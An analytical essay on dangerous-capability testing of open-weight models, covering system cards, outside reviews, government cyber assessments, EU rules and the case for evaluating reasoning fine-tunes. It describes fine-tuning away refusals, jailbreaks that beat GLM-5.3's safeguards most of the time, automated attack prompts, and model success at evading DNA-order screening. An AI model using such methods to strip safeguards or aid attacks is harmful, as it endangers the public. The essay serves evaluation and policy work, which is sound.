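A score below o3's was reassuring in August 2025, when o3 was among the strongest models available. It would be much less reassuring for a release in December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, scored 48.0 percent on TroubleshootingBench, well above the expert reference of 36.4 percent that o3 had failed to reach. In SecureBio's tests, the best version of Sol scored 53.5 percent on VCT, compared with 43.8 percent for o3, and 68.4 percent on HPCT. OpenAI treats all three models, including the smallest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

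The change in cybersecurity has been even larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates Astra Critical, the level above High. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, no model in OpenAI's comparison could complete an attack on a small simulated network unaided.

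ProtocolQA has proved more stubborn. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 percent, slightly above the median expert but still well below the reference of 54.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticize its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. By OpenAI's count, the three made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, although the figures in METR's table add up to 8. METR had marked six of its recommendations as urgent. It considers five of those carried out and the sixth only partly carried out.

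Several of METR's suggestions concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a better ProtocolQA score might have been enough to rate a model High. After the review, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added training material that more closely resembled the test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below the experts, which is better evidence that it lacks this skill than if OpenAI had trained it only on general biology.

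The review was narrower than a full independent audit. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that concerned catastrophic risk and the quality of its testing. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. The draft METR received contained preliminary results for o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but says its conclusions did not change.

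OpenAI only partly followed the urgent recommendation to state clearly which results would lead it to rate a model High. It first replied that it decides holistically, considering test scores together with threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

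Without the rule, an outsider can't check the verdict, and the choice of reference can decide whether a model passes a test. On the tacit knowledge test, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 percent, but none beat the 80 percent score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI used the 80 percent score as the reference on that test, but the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench. If it had used the 80th-percentile expert on both, gpt-oss would have passed one more test.

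OpenAI's later rating of GPT-5.6 raises a similar problem. The model exceeded the reference score on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. o3 had also passed three of four and fallen short on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI rated it below High. The two ratings may be consistent, because the later set of tests included TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 fell short. By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing a reference score for each test and the number of tests the model had passed, but it still had not published how many a model must pass to be rated High.

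### The well-meaning company in between

METR also described a case that OpenAI had left out of its threat model. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and release the new weights, which an attacker could then download and train further. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in that case.

OpenAI's threat model limits one attacker to a seven-figure budget for further training the released weights. A company might spend more than that to improve the model, and it might have years of laboratory records, including failed experiments, that an attacker could not collect. If the company released the improved model, the attacker would get it for free and still have the full budget to spend.

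Wallace and colleagues recognize that harmless training, for example in general science, can produce dangerous skills as a by-product. But their threat model leaves out the possibility that several people add to the model in turn, each with their own money and data. This has already happened with reasoning, when the Tina team spent its $9 on a model that DeepSeek had trained from an Alibaba base model.

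## Inkling, Kimi K3 and the EU code: what other evaluators assume about outsiders

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most other frontier open-weight models described no tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues worry that evaluators may therefore miss dangerous skills, and that developers have a reason to add superficial safeguards. They cite s1 as evidence that a small fine-tune and longer reasoning can raise a model's scores well above those advertised. They call this hidden room for improvement a capability overhang and consider it poorly understood in open-weight models.

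At least one developer has since reported adversarial fine-tuning, though that developer changed less about its model than OpenAI had. The British and American governments have tested several open-weight models without modifying them.

### Inkling: refusals removed, no skill added

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organizations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous skills in computer intrusion and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines then fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its own tests of dangerous skills on them. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already gave.

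The company presents this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it only describes training the models to stop refusing requests, not to get better at biology or hacking. The result therefore covers an outsider who removes refusals but not one who also adds skill. The company also doesn't specify a budget for the imagined attacker.

That omission may matter little for a model like Inkling, which already reasons before it answers, since OpenAI's capability training may have added little to gpt-oss. But a model that knows more biology might gain more from such training, and Thinking Machines was well placed to test this because it had published Lu's experiment on cheap distillation.

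Later scores support the company's claim that comparable models were available. Inkling scored 55.5 percent on the text-only part of VCT in Reflection's tests, a point below GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Inkling, GLM-5.2 and one other model passed every attempt at a task that involved dividing DNA sequences into pieces a supplier could make. Reflection tested all of these models without fine-tuning them, so its figures cannot show which would improve most if outsiders fine-tuned them.

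Thinking Machines also hopes that developers can keep dangerous biology out of a model by filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But it concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the missing knowledge for itself, and it treats this as an open question. The possibility matters for any model without a reasoning stage, because training such a model on mathematics could undo some of the filtering.

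For future releases, Thinking Machines proposes that a developer could host a model before publishing its parameters and let approved users fine-tune it there. The developer could watch what they add, and withdraw access if the results were alarming. Thinking Machines would benefit commercially from this idea because it sells this kind of hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, but the approach would give a developer evidence about outsiders' modifications while it could still decide against release.

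### Beam: new prompts and tools, but no further training

Reflection rated its model Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection tested Beam hard before giving this rating, but it describes no tests on a version trained to stop refusing requests or to gain dangerous skills.

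Reflection varied the conditions around the model instead. It gave Beam web search and ten hostile instructions, such as one to ignore its safety training. It hired Gray Swan, a security company, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each harmful scenario. It also tested two compressed versions. Compression, which Casper and colleagues list among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, made almost no difference here. Beam declined or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests at full precision, and 88.5 and 89.7 percent in the compressed versions.

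On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6 percent, while most of the 13 models compared refused under 36 percent. This is an advantage in ordinary use, but an outsider can train the refusals away. Removing them would probably change Beam's knowledge scores only a little. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9 percent of the questions, and leaving those out raises its score from 37.9 to 39.8 percent.

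Training for capability might change more. In one computer exercise, models tried to get DNA sequences past the software that screens orders for dangerous material. Beam averaged 27.9 percent and ranked eleventh of the 13 models, but it scored 51.6 percent and ranked fifth when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence counted. Reflection attributes the gap to Beam choosing and carrying out strategies inconsistently. RL and training on a model's own successes are good at reducing such inconsistency, so a fine-tuned Beam might do much better than the released one. However, the exercise had only ten sequences, and other models could improve in the same way.

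Reflection acknowledges a similar limit in its 50 hacking challenges. It ran the models in its own general-purpose agent software, which it had not adapted to computer security, and it expects better software could raise the scores materially. It doubts this would change the rating, because success fell steeply on the harder challenges. An outside company, Irregular, found the same pattern. Beam succeeded on 43 to 60 percent of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

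### What the British and American institutes tested

Government evaluators, by contrast, usually test models that somebody else has built and already released. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It was also tested on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

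UK AISI did not use training to remove refusals. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro seldom refused, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro did, a few repeated attempts were enough to get an answer. The institute also did no special elicitation or optimization for the open models, and concludes that it "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger model, from Moonshot AI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of UK AISI. The two published the assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the parameters, so they probably could not have fine-tuned the model. Its hosting arrangements also limited them to a selection of tests.

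Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software for running web pages' code, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

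An outsider may be able to improve on one success in ten by repeating the attempt, without any training. If each attempt on this undefended network has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, although ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with the open model would cost as much as one with Opus.

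CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed about the version it tested. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers at the maximum thinking setting, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It tested the model only with its trained refusals in place. This hardly mattered for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests in conversation.

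A test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, shows how much refusals can matter with other models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

In biology, CAISI measured only whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology. Evidence of how well these models troubleshoot laboratory work has to come from other evaluators, such as Reflection.

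### Is the underestimate slight?

UK AISI's word "slightly" is a judgement, and some of the institutes' results suggest that modest changes in setup can matter. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when a prompt that Z.ai recommends was left out. GLM-5.2 also scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 report and 24 percent in the later joint assessment, a difference equal to about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

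The effect of further training is harder to guess. UK AISI notes that a model may stop partway through a simulated attack because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step, or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The number of completed steps does not show which is the cause. An outsider could address the planning problem with general training in long computer tasks. OpenThinker3-7B lacked this training, but harmless practice material for it is easy to find.

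OpenAI measured only a small gain after training gpt-oss on hacking contests, which also supports UK AISI's view. Like gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are finished reasoning models, so "slightly" is plausible for them, though it would not be for a base model.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers dangerous capabilities, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

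Companies that sign the code agree to minimize the risk of under-elicitation, and the code lists fine-tuning as one method. Their testing must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". It must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the tools they will connect to it.

On a plain reading, the code covers the reasoning stage. If the relevant misuser can pay $20 for a fine-tune on public traces, an evaluator who skips that step has not matched the misuser's abilities. But the code doesn't specify a budget or a reasoning stage, so each company decides which misusers are relevant and what they can do. A company that assumes the misuser is a lone novice could test much less than OpenAI did and still argue that it had complied.

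The code also requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they release the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. A model protected only by trained refusals would have difficulty meeting that standard once anyone could download it.

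The code does not forbid open release, but it suggests holding the parameters back at first as one possible safeguard. The duty to protect the parameters from theft lasts only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A company is also exempt from that duty if its model is less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, and a base model might qualify for it only because nobody has yet put the model through reasoning training.

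Under the timetable in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission began enforcing these obligations on general-purpose models, with fines if necessary, on August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025, such as the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

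### The one-third line

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with legal duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Even then, the new provider only has to document the changes and the added training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission still judges individual cases, but it bases its enforcement on them.

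A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took. The law firm Freshfields explains that, if the modifier cannot estimate it either, the line is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. For Beam, the figure can be estimated. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, a third of its pretraining comes to

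$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 6\times(2.34\times10^{10})\times(2.38\times10^{13})\approx 1.1\times10^{24}$$

operations. Reflection's later training would raise the line further.

The s1 run took about $4.5\times10^{18}$ operations and cost about $20.50. The table shows how many such runs would add up to each line, and their total cost at the same efficiency and price.

| Original model | One-third line (operations) | Runs the size of s1's | Cost |
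|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown computation, no systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 7,400 | $150,000 |
| Beam, counting pretraining only | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | about 250,000 | $5 million |
| Unknown computation, systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | 740,000 | $15 million |

A much larger fine-tune would also stay below all three thresholds. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples, as DeepSeek did, takes roughly $2\times10^{21}$ operations, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) similarly reports that few current modifications are expected to reach the threshold.

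The threshold is based on computation, which is a poor guide to how much a modification changes what a model can do. A team that turns a base model into a strong reasoner for $20 will normally have no duty to test the result for dangerous skills, even if it publishes the new version for anyone to download. The Commission sensibly wants small developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork. But as a result, only the original developer has a clear duty to consider what a reasoning stage would add, and only if the original model has systemic risk.

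That condition could exclude some capable models. Beam's pretraining took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, a third of the amount at which the law presumes systemic risk. Whether Beam crosses that threshold depends on the rest of its training, which included four weeks of RL on 10,500 processors.

### The American framework

In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported, after GLM-5.2's release in June, that the framework did not yet cover open models. If so, an American developer of open-weight models could not volunteer them for federal review under it.

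CAISI's work partly fills the gap. Its report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after that model's release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came a week after Moonshot launched the model. Tests at that point can warn defenders but come too late to influence the release.

The table compares the main tests. "None reported" means that the evaluator describes no such training.

| Evaluator and model | Version tested | Refusals removed | Capability training added | Assumed budget |
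|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Fine-tuned versions, with a browser for biology | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | Seven figures in dollars |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling and Inkling-Small | Released models and fine-tuned variants | Yes | None reported | None stated |
| Reflection, Beam | Mainly the released model, plus compressed versions | No, hostile prompts only | None reported | No training budget; up to 200 attempts per scenario by an automated attacker |
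| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Released models | No, but it repeated refused tasks | No | No training budget; 100 million tokens per simulated network attack |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Hosted model, before the deadline for releasing its parameters | No | None reported | No training budget; 100 million tokens per simulated network attack |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded model, compressed as Z.ai appears to serve it | No | None reported | None stated |

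## Should evaluators assume that outsiders will add the reasoning stage?

The models in these tests could already reason at length when they were released, so their evaluators, unlike evaluators of a base model, did not have to decide what to do about a missing reasoning stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a general rule, judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it performs as released. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2.

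For the reasoning stage, the argument for this rule has five premises:

1. A base model scores low on tests of dangerous skills partly because it does not reason at length.
2. Outsiders can add that reasoning cheaply.
3. The added skill carries over to hazardous tasks if the model has the knowledge they require.
4. Somebody will add it, perhaps with good intentions, and publish the result.
5. The developer cannot take the model back.

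If all five claims are true, testing only the base model underestimates the hazard of releasing it, and nobody can undo the mistake. The evidence is much stronger for some of the claims than for others.

### Low scores and cheap training

In mathematics, a base model's low score clearly reflects missing reasoning. Two fixed tokens at the start of each reply raised Olmo's score on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent without teaching it anything. The evidence from laboratory tests is weaker. SecureBio found that models without a reasoning stage had already overtaken virologists on VCT, so the lack of that stage is unlikely to be the whole reason for a very low score there. Ordinary instruction training might also raise the score, but an outsider can add both kinds of training, so it hardly matters for judging hazard which one does.

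The cost is well established for models of moderate size. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on public traces costs about $20, or $7,500 to $11,300 with a training set the size of DeepSeek's. These figures are consistent with *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed ways to improve a finished model and found that the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it.

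The largest models are harder for outsiders to train. Amazon's open-weight Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Training computation grows with the number used per token, so a run like s1's would cost about $35 at the same efficiency, and one like DeepSeek's $13,000 to $19,000. But all the parameters have to fit in memory, and at two bytes each they take up 2.2 terabytes, which fills the memory of 28 H100 processors before training starts. Few hobbyists can set that up, though renting the processors for an afternoon costs only a few hundred dollars. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse of the largest open-weight models.

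### Whether the skill carries over

This premise has the least support. Mathematics traces improved OpenThoughts' science exam scores as much as chemistry traces did. But reasoning traces helped much less in medicine than in mathematics, and a small Qwen model that could already reason predicted almost no chemical reactions correctly. None of these experiments tested a base model's troubleshooting before and after a reasoning stage.

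This evidence is enough to justify running the experiment, because the fine-tune takes less than a day of an expert's time, but a developer could fairly object that it is too little to justify holding back a model. If the score rises, the evaluator no longer needs the premise. If it doesn't, the model may lack the knowledge, or the fine-tune may have been too small, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B.

An evaluator can partly separate those two explanations by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract, which showed that they lacked the facts. A model that still fails with the facts supplied probably has trouble reasoning about them, in which case a larger fine-tune is worth trying.

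### Who would do the training

Outsiders have repeatedly shown that they will add the reasoning stage and give away the result. The teams behind Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos, s1 and LIMO all did so, and none of them meant any harm. People who remove models' refusals are just as active. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

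However, outsiders mostly choose models that are already good and may ignore a mediocre one, in which case a malicious user would have to do the training alone. The assumption that outsiders will add the reasoning stage is therefore less certain for weak models, but it also matters least for them.

Tse and colleagues divide outsiders into four groups: ordinary users who run a model unmodified, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's. They stress that the groups help one another. For example, a professional team can publish a modified version that an ordinary user then downloads. Evaluators should therefore base their budget on what anyone is likely to spend on a version they publish, which may be far more than the person misusing it could afford.

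Developers often add the reasoning stage themselves. The Allen Institute released both a base model and a reasoning model, Think, and Alibaba released both kinds of model for Qwen3-8B. In such cases, an evaluator can test the reasoning model and treat its score as a minimum for what outsiders could reach from the base. Judging the hazard is harder when a developer releases only a base model.

### No way back

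*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement, but neither step removes the copies people already have.

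A developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release, so excessive caution is easier to correct than excessive confidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. Another reason, according to Davidson and colleagues, is that a developer has less need to anticipate every improvement if it can watch how customers use the model and cut off the dangerous ones. A developer can't do this when the model runs on someone else's machine.

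Because an open-weight release can't be reversed, underestimating the model's hazard is more serious, though harm is no more likely. How much more serious depends on whether the model offers anything new to someone who wants to misuse it.

### Why train a model when a finished one is free?

A misuser who can download a strong reasoning model has little reason to build a weaker one, and in hacking, such a model already exists. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI reports similar evidence of the model's capability in *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that were public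 but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

This objection is right about most base models. The assumption matters mainly when the new model contains more information about a hazardous subject than any model people can already download, or would become stronger than all of them after training.

The room for such a model depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model now scored 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have had equally good models in private for longer.

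Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index from January to May 2026. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 half a year or more behind the best closed models. UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones, possibly because developers had trained on material resembling the public questions.

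A company that published a base model as good as the one a leading closed model was built on could advance open-weight models by several months at once. Most releases do much less. Ergo appeared about a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored lower, so it added little general ability. But a general index is a poor guide to any one subject, and a base model that is behind overall could still contain more knowledge of virology than every model ahead of it.

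### Worst-case capability at a stated budget

To apply the assumption, an evaluator has to say how much outsiders might spend. Let $s$ be the score on a test of a hazardous skill, and let $A(b)$ be the set of all modifications that cost no more than a budget $b$, including leaving the model alone. The worst-case capability of a model $M$ at that budget is

$$W(M,b)=\max_{m\in A(b)} s(m(M)).$$

The highest score that outsiders could reach by modifying a model can only rise as their budget grows. Nobody can measure this maximum exactly, because even one kind of fine-tune can vary in its data, length and settings, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. The best score an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the maximum, and the evaluator should report which modifications produced it.

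For marginal risk, the useful comparison is between the new model and the best existing one when both have had the same budget spent on them:

$$\Delta(b)=W(M_{\text{new}},b)-\max_{M\in E}W(M,b),$$

where $E$ contains every model people can already download, including finished reasoning models. Modifying only the new model, as Wallace and colleagues did, makes it look too dangerous by comparison. An evaluator who compares an unmodified base model with finished reasoning models makes the opposite mistake.

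Suppose an evaluator is comparing two base models, Alder and Birch. Alder is new and has a lot of biology knowledge, but its training data included no reasoning traces. Birch, which anyone can already download, has less biology knowledge, but its mid-training data included many traces. The evaluator gives both models a troubleshooting exam on which experts score 40 percent, and will advise against releasing Alder if it scores above 40 percent and more than 5 points above Birch.

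| Budget | Alder (%) | Birch (%) | Difference | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, prompts and settings only | 18 | 30 | −12 | Release |
| $20, a thousand traces | 31 | 33 | −2 | Release |
| $10,000, a large distillation | 46 | 36 | +10 | Hold back |

The advice changes at the largest budget because Alder keeps improving, while Birch, which already had much of its reasoning training, is soon limited by its knowledge. An evaluator who stopped at $20 would have called the release harmless, although a gain of 13 points for $20 was a good reason to spend more. If the evaluator had modified only Alder, the difference between the two models at $10,000 would have been 16 points instead of 10.

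If people can also download a finished reasoning model that scores 45 percent at the largest budget, Alder's lead shrinks to one point, and the advice is again to release.

An outsider who spends $10,000 training a model on public mathematics traces is in a very different position from one who spends the same amount but also owns years of laboratory records. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle it is to get training data, so the evaluator should state what data the imagined outsider has, as well as the budget.

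The difference in scores is also only one part of the risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. The evaluator specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, assesses the defences that would exist without them, presents evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. A ten-point difference on an exam might matter a great deal if defences against the threat are weak, but very little if a supplier's routine checks would stop it.

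### An assumption with no natural end

An evaluator who allows for training that nobody has done yet has no obvious place to stop, because better teacher models and tools will appear. A reader of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, remarked that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the model comes out. If evaluators had to allow for everything anyone might ever do to a model, no release could pass.

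Assuming that outsiders will add the reasoning stage is narrower than that, because the teachers, traces and recipes are already public and people use them routinely. An evaluator can fix the date as well as the budget, and count only what outsiders could do with the teachers and tools available on that day. OpenAI set a similar limit for gpt-oss when it undertook to test "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify the model.

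Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when people combine several improvements for the same task, though they found too little data to test this. OpenAI's small gains from further training of gpt-oss, which had already had a long reasoning stage, are consistent with this. The assumption that outsiders will add a reasoning stage covers the step from a base model to a reasoning model, where the gain is large.

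A fixed date still leaves out methods developed later, and the model will be in circulation for years. The evaluator can allow for those methods with a safety margin and later tests, which take less work than trying to predict them.

### The costs of doing the training

Even $11,300 is a small expense for a company that has spent millions on a base model, but it is a larger one for a university group or anyone who wants to test the thousands of models shared online. Tse and colleagues would adjust the effort to the model, with the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models and simplified tests for those well below them. An evaluator could reasonably skip the fine-tune for a base model that clearly knows less than existing open-weight models.

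The training also produces a more dangerous model than the base model, and somebody could steal it. OpenAI faced the same problem after training gpt-oss on biology and hacking, and kept those versions private. The problem is smaller for a general reasoning fine-tune, which uses harmless mathematics and code. If the developer releases the base model, outsiders can make much the same model from public data. If the result is alarming enough that the developer withholds the base model, the developer can delete the fine-tuned copy or guard it like any other unreleased model.

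If evaluators become too cautious, they do more serious harm to research. Much of what is known about reasoning in language models comes from experiments on open base models. Wang and colleagues could make "chicken" a cue for reasoning only because the Allen Institute had published a version of Olmo from before mid-training. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the state of the art. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* states that its own method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out both the benefits of release and the harm of withholding the model.

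The best reply is that the assumption is about how to measure hazard, and developers don't have to withhold a model because it scores high. They can release it gradually. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely on its own servers, and published the parameters last. Gradual release can give defenders a head start, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that it did not give GLM-5.3 strong safeguards. It is also less useful to researchers who need the parameters themselves, some of whom would have to wait.

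### Four practices compared

An evaluator of a base model has four main options, which can be combined. The costs below are for a model with 32 billion parameters and exclude the hazardous-capability test.

| Practice | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as released | None | Misses whatever outsiders add |
| Elicit more without training | A few dollars | A low score may hide what training would bring out |
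| Carry out a standard reasoning fine-tune | $20 to $11,300 | The result depends on the recipe and the amount of data |
| Add a safety margin | None | Nobody knows how large it should be |

Testing the model as released is fair to the developer in that it measures what the developer made. But it also gives developers a reason to release models in their least finished form. A company could publish a base model, report a low hazard score, and leave outsiders to add the reasoning stage.

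Low-effort elicitation mostly removes that incentive for newer base models, many of which were trained on reasoning traces. But a low score doesn't show much about what the model could do after further training, so the evaluator then has to train it to find out more.

Evaluators can answer the question most directly by running a standard reasoning fine-tune. This would work best if they agreed on the recipe, such as one public set of traces and one number of passes, so that they could compare scores between models. Özcan and colleagues complain that open-weight developers have no shared standard and each relies on its own judgement. Evaluators should run fine-tunes of at least two sizes and check afterwards that the model still writes complete reasoning traces. Even this leaves some capability unmeasured, because a standard recipe won't be the best one for every model.

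Davidson and colleagues recommend safety margins, which they call safety buffers, and credit Anthropic with an early version. They suggest testing a model with the best improvements available and treating the score as a lower bound. The developer then takes precautions below the score it considers dangerous, so that later improvements don't make the model dangerous unnoticed. In Anthropic's 2023 version, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time, and passing half the tasks triggered the precautions.

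The size of the margin is hard to choose because reasoning traces raise scores much more in mathematics than in science, so a margin that fits mathematics would be far too large for science. Davidson and colleagues compare improvements by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed for the same gain. For an early case of learning from a teacher's written explanations, they estimate about ten times as much, although the fine-tuning used only 2.5 percent of the original computation. A developer could therefore check how a model trained with ten times the computation does on the same test. But Davidson and colleagues put little trust in any single estimate, and this one predates reasoning models.

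Developers may not say how they chose their margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 percent for its account of how it allows for later improvements. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements and forecasts the company had used, and noted that reasoning models can gain more than other models from extra computation while answering.

A margin is a poor substitute for a $20 fine-tune because it replaces a measurement with a guess. It makes more sense to add the margin to the fine-tuned model's results. The fine-tune then measures what outsiders can do today, and the margin only has to account for what better teacher models might add.

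### The most capable version, and the next one

The former OpenAI researcher would go further than a general fine-tune, arguing in the essay that companies underestimate their models' risks unless they train versions specially for dangerous tasks and test those. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited evidence that it was doing so. Another reader, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that such tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. That is too harsh if a test finds a dangerous capability, but a low score from a weak test can reassure people who would otherwise have stayed careful.

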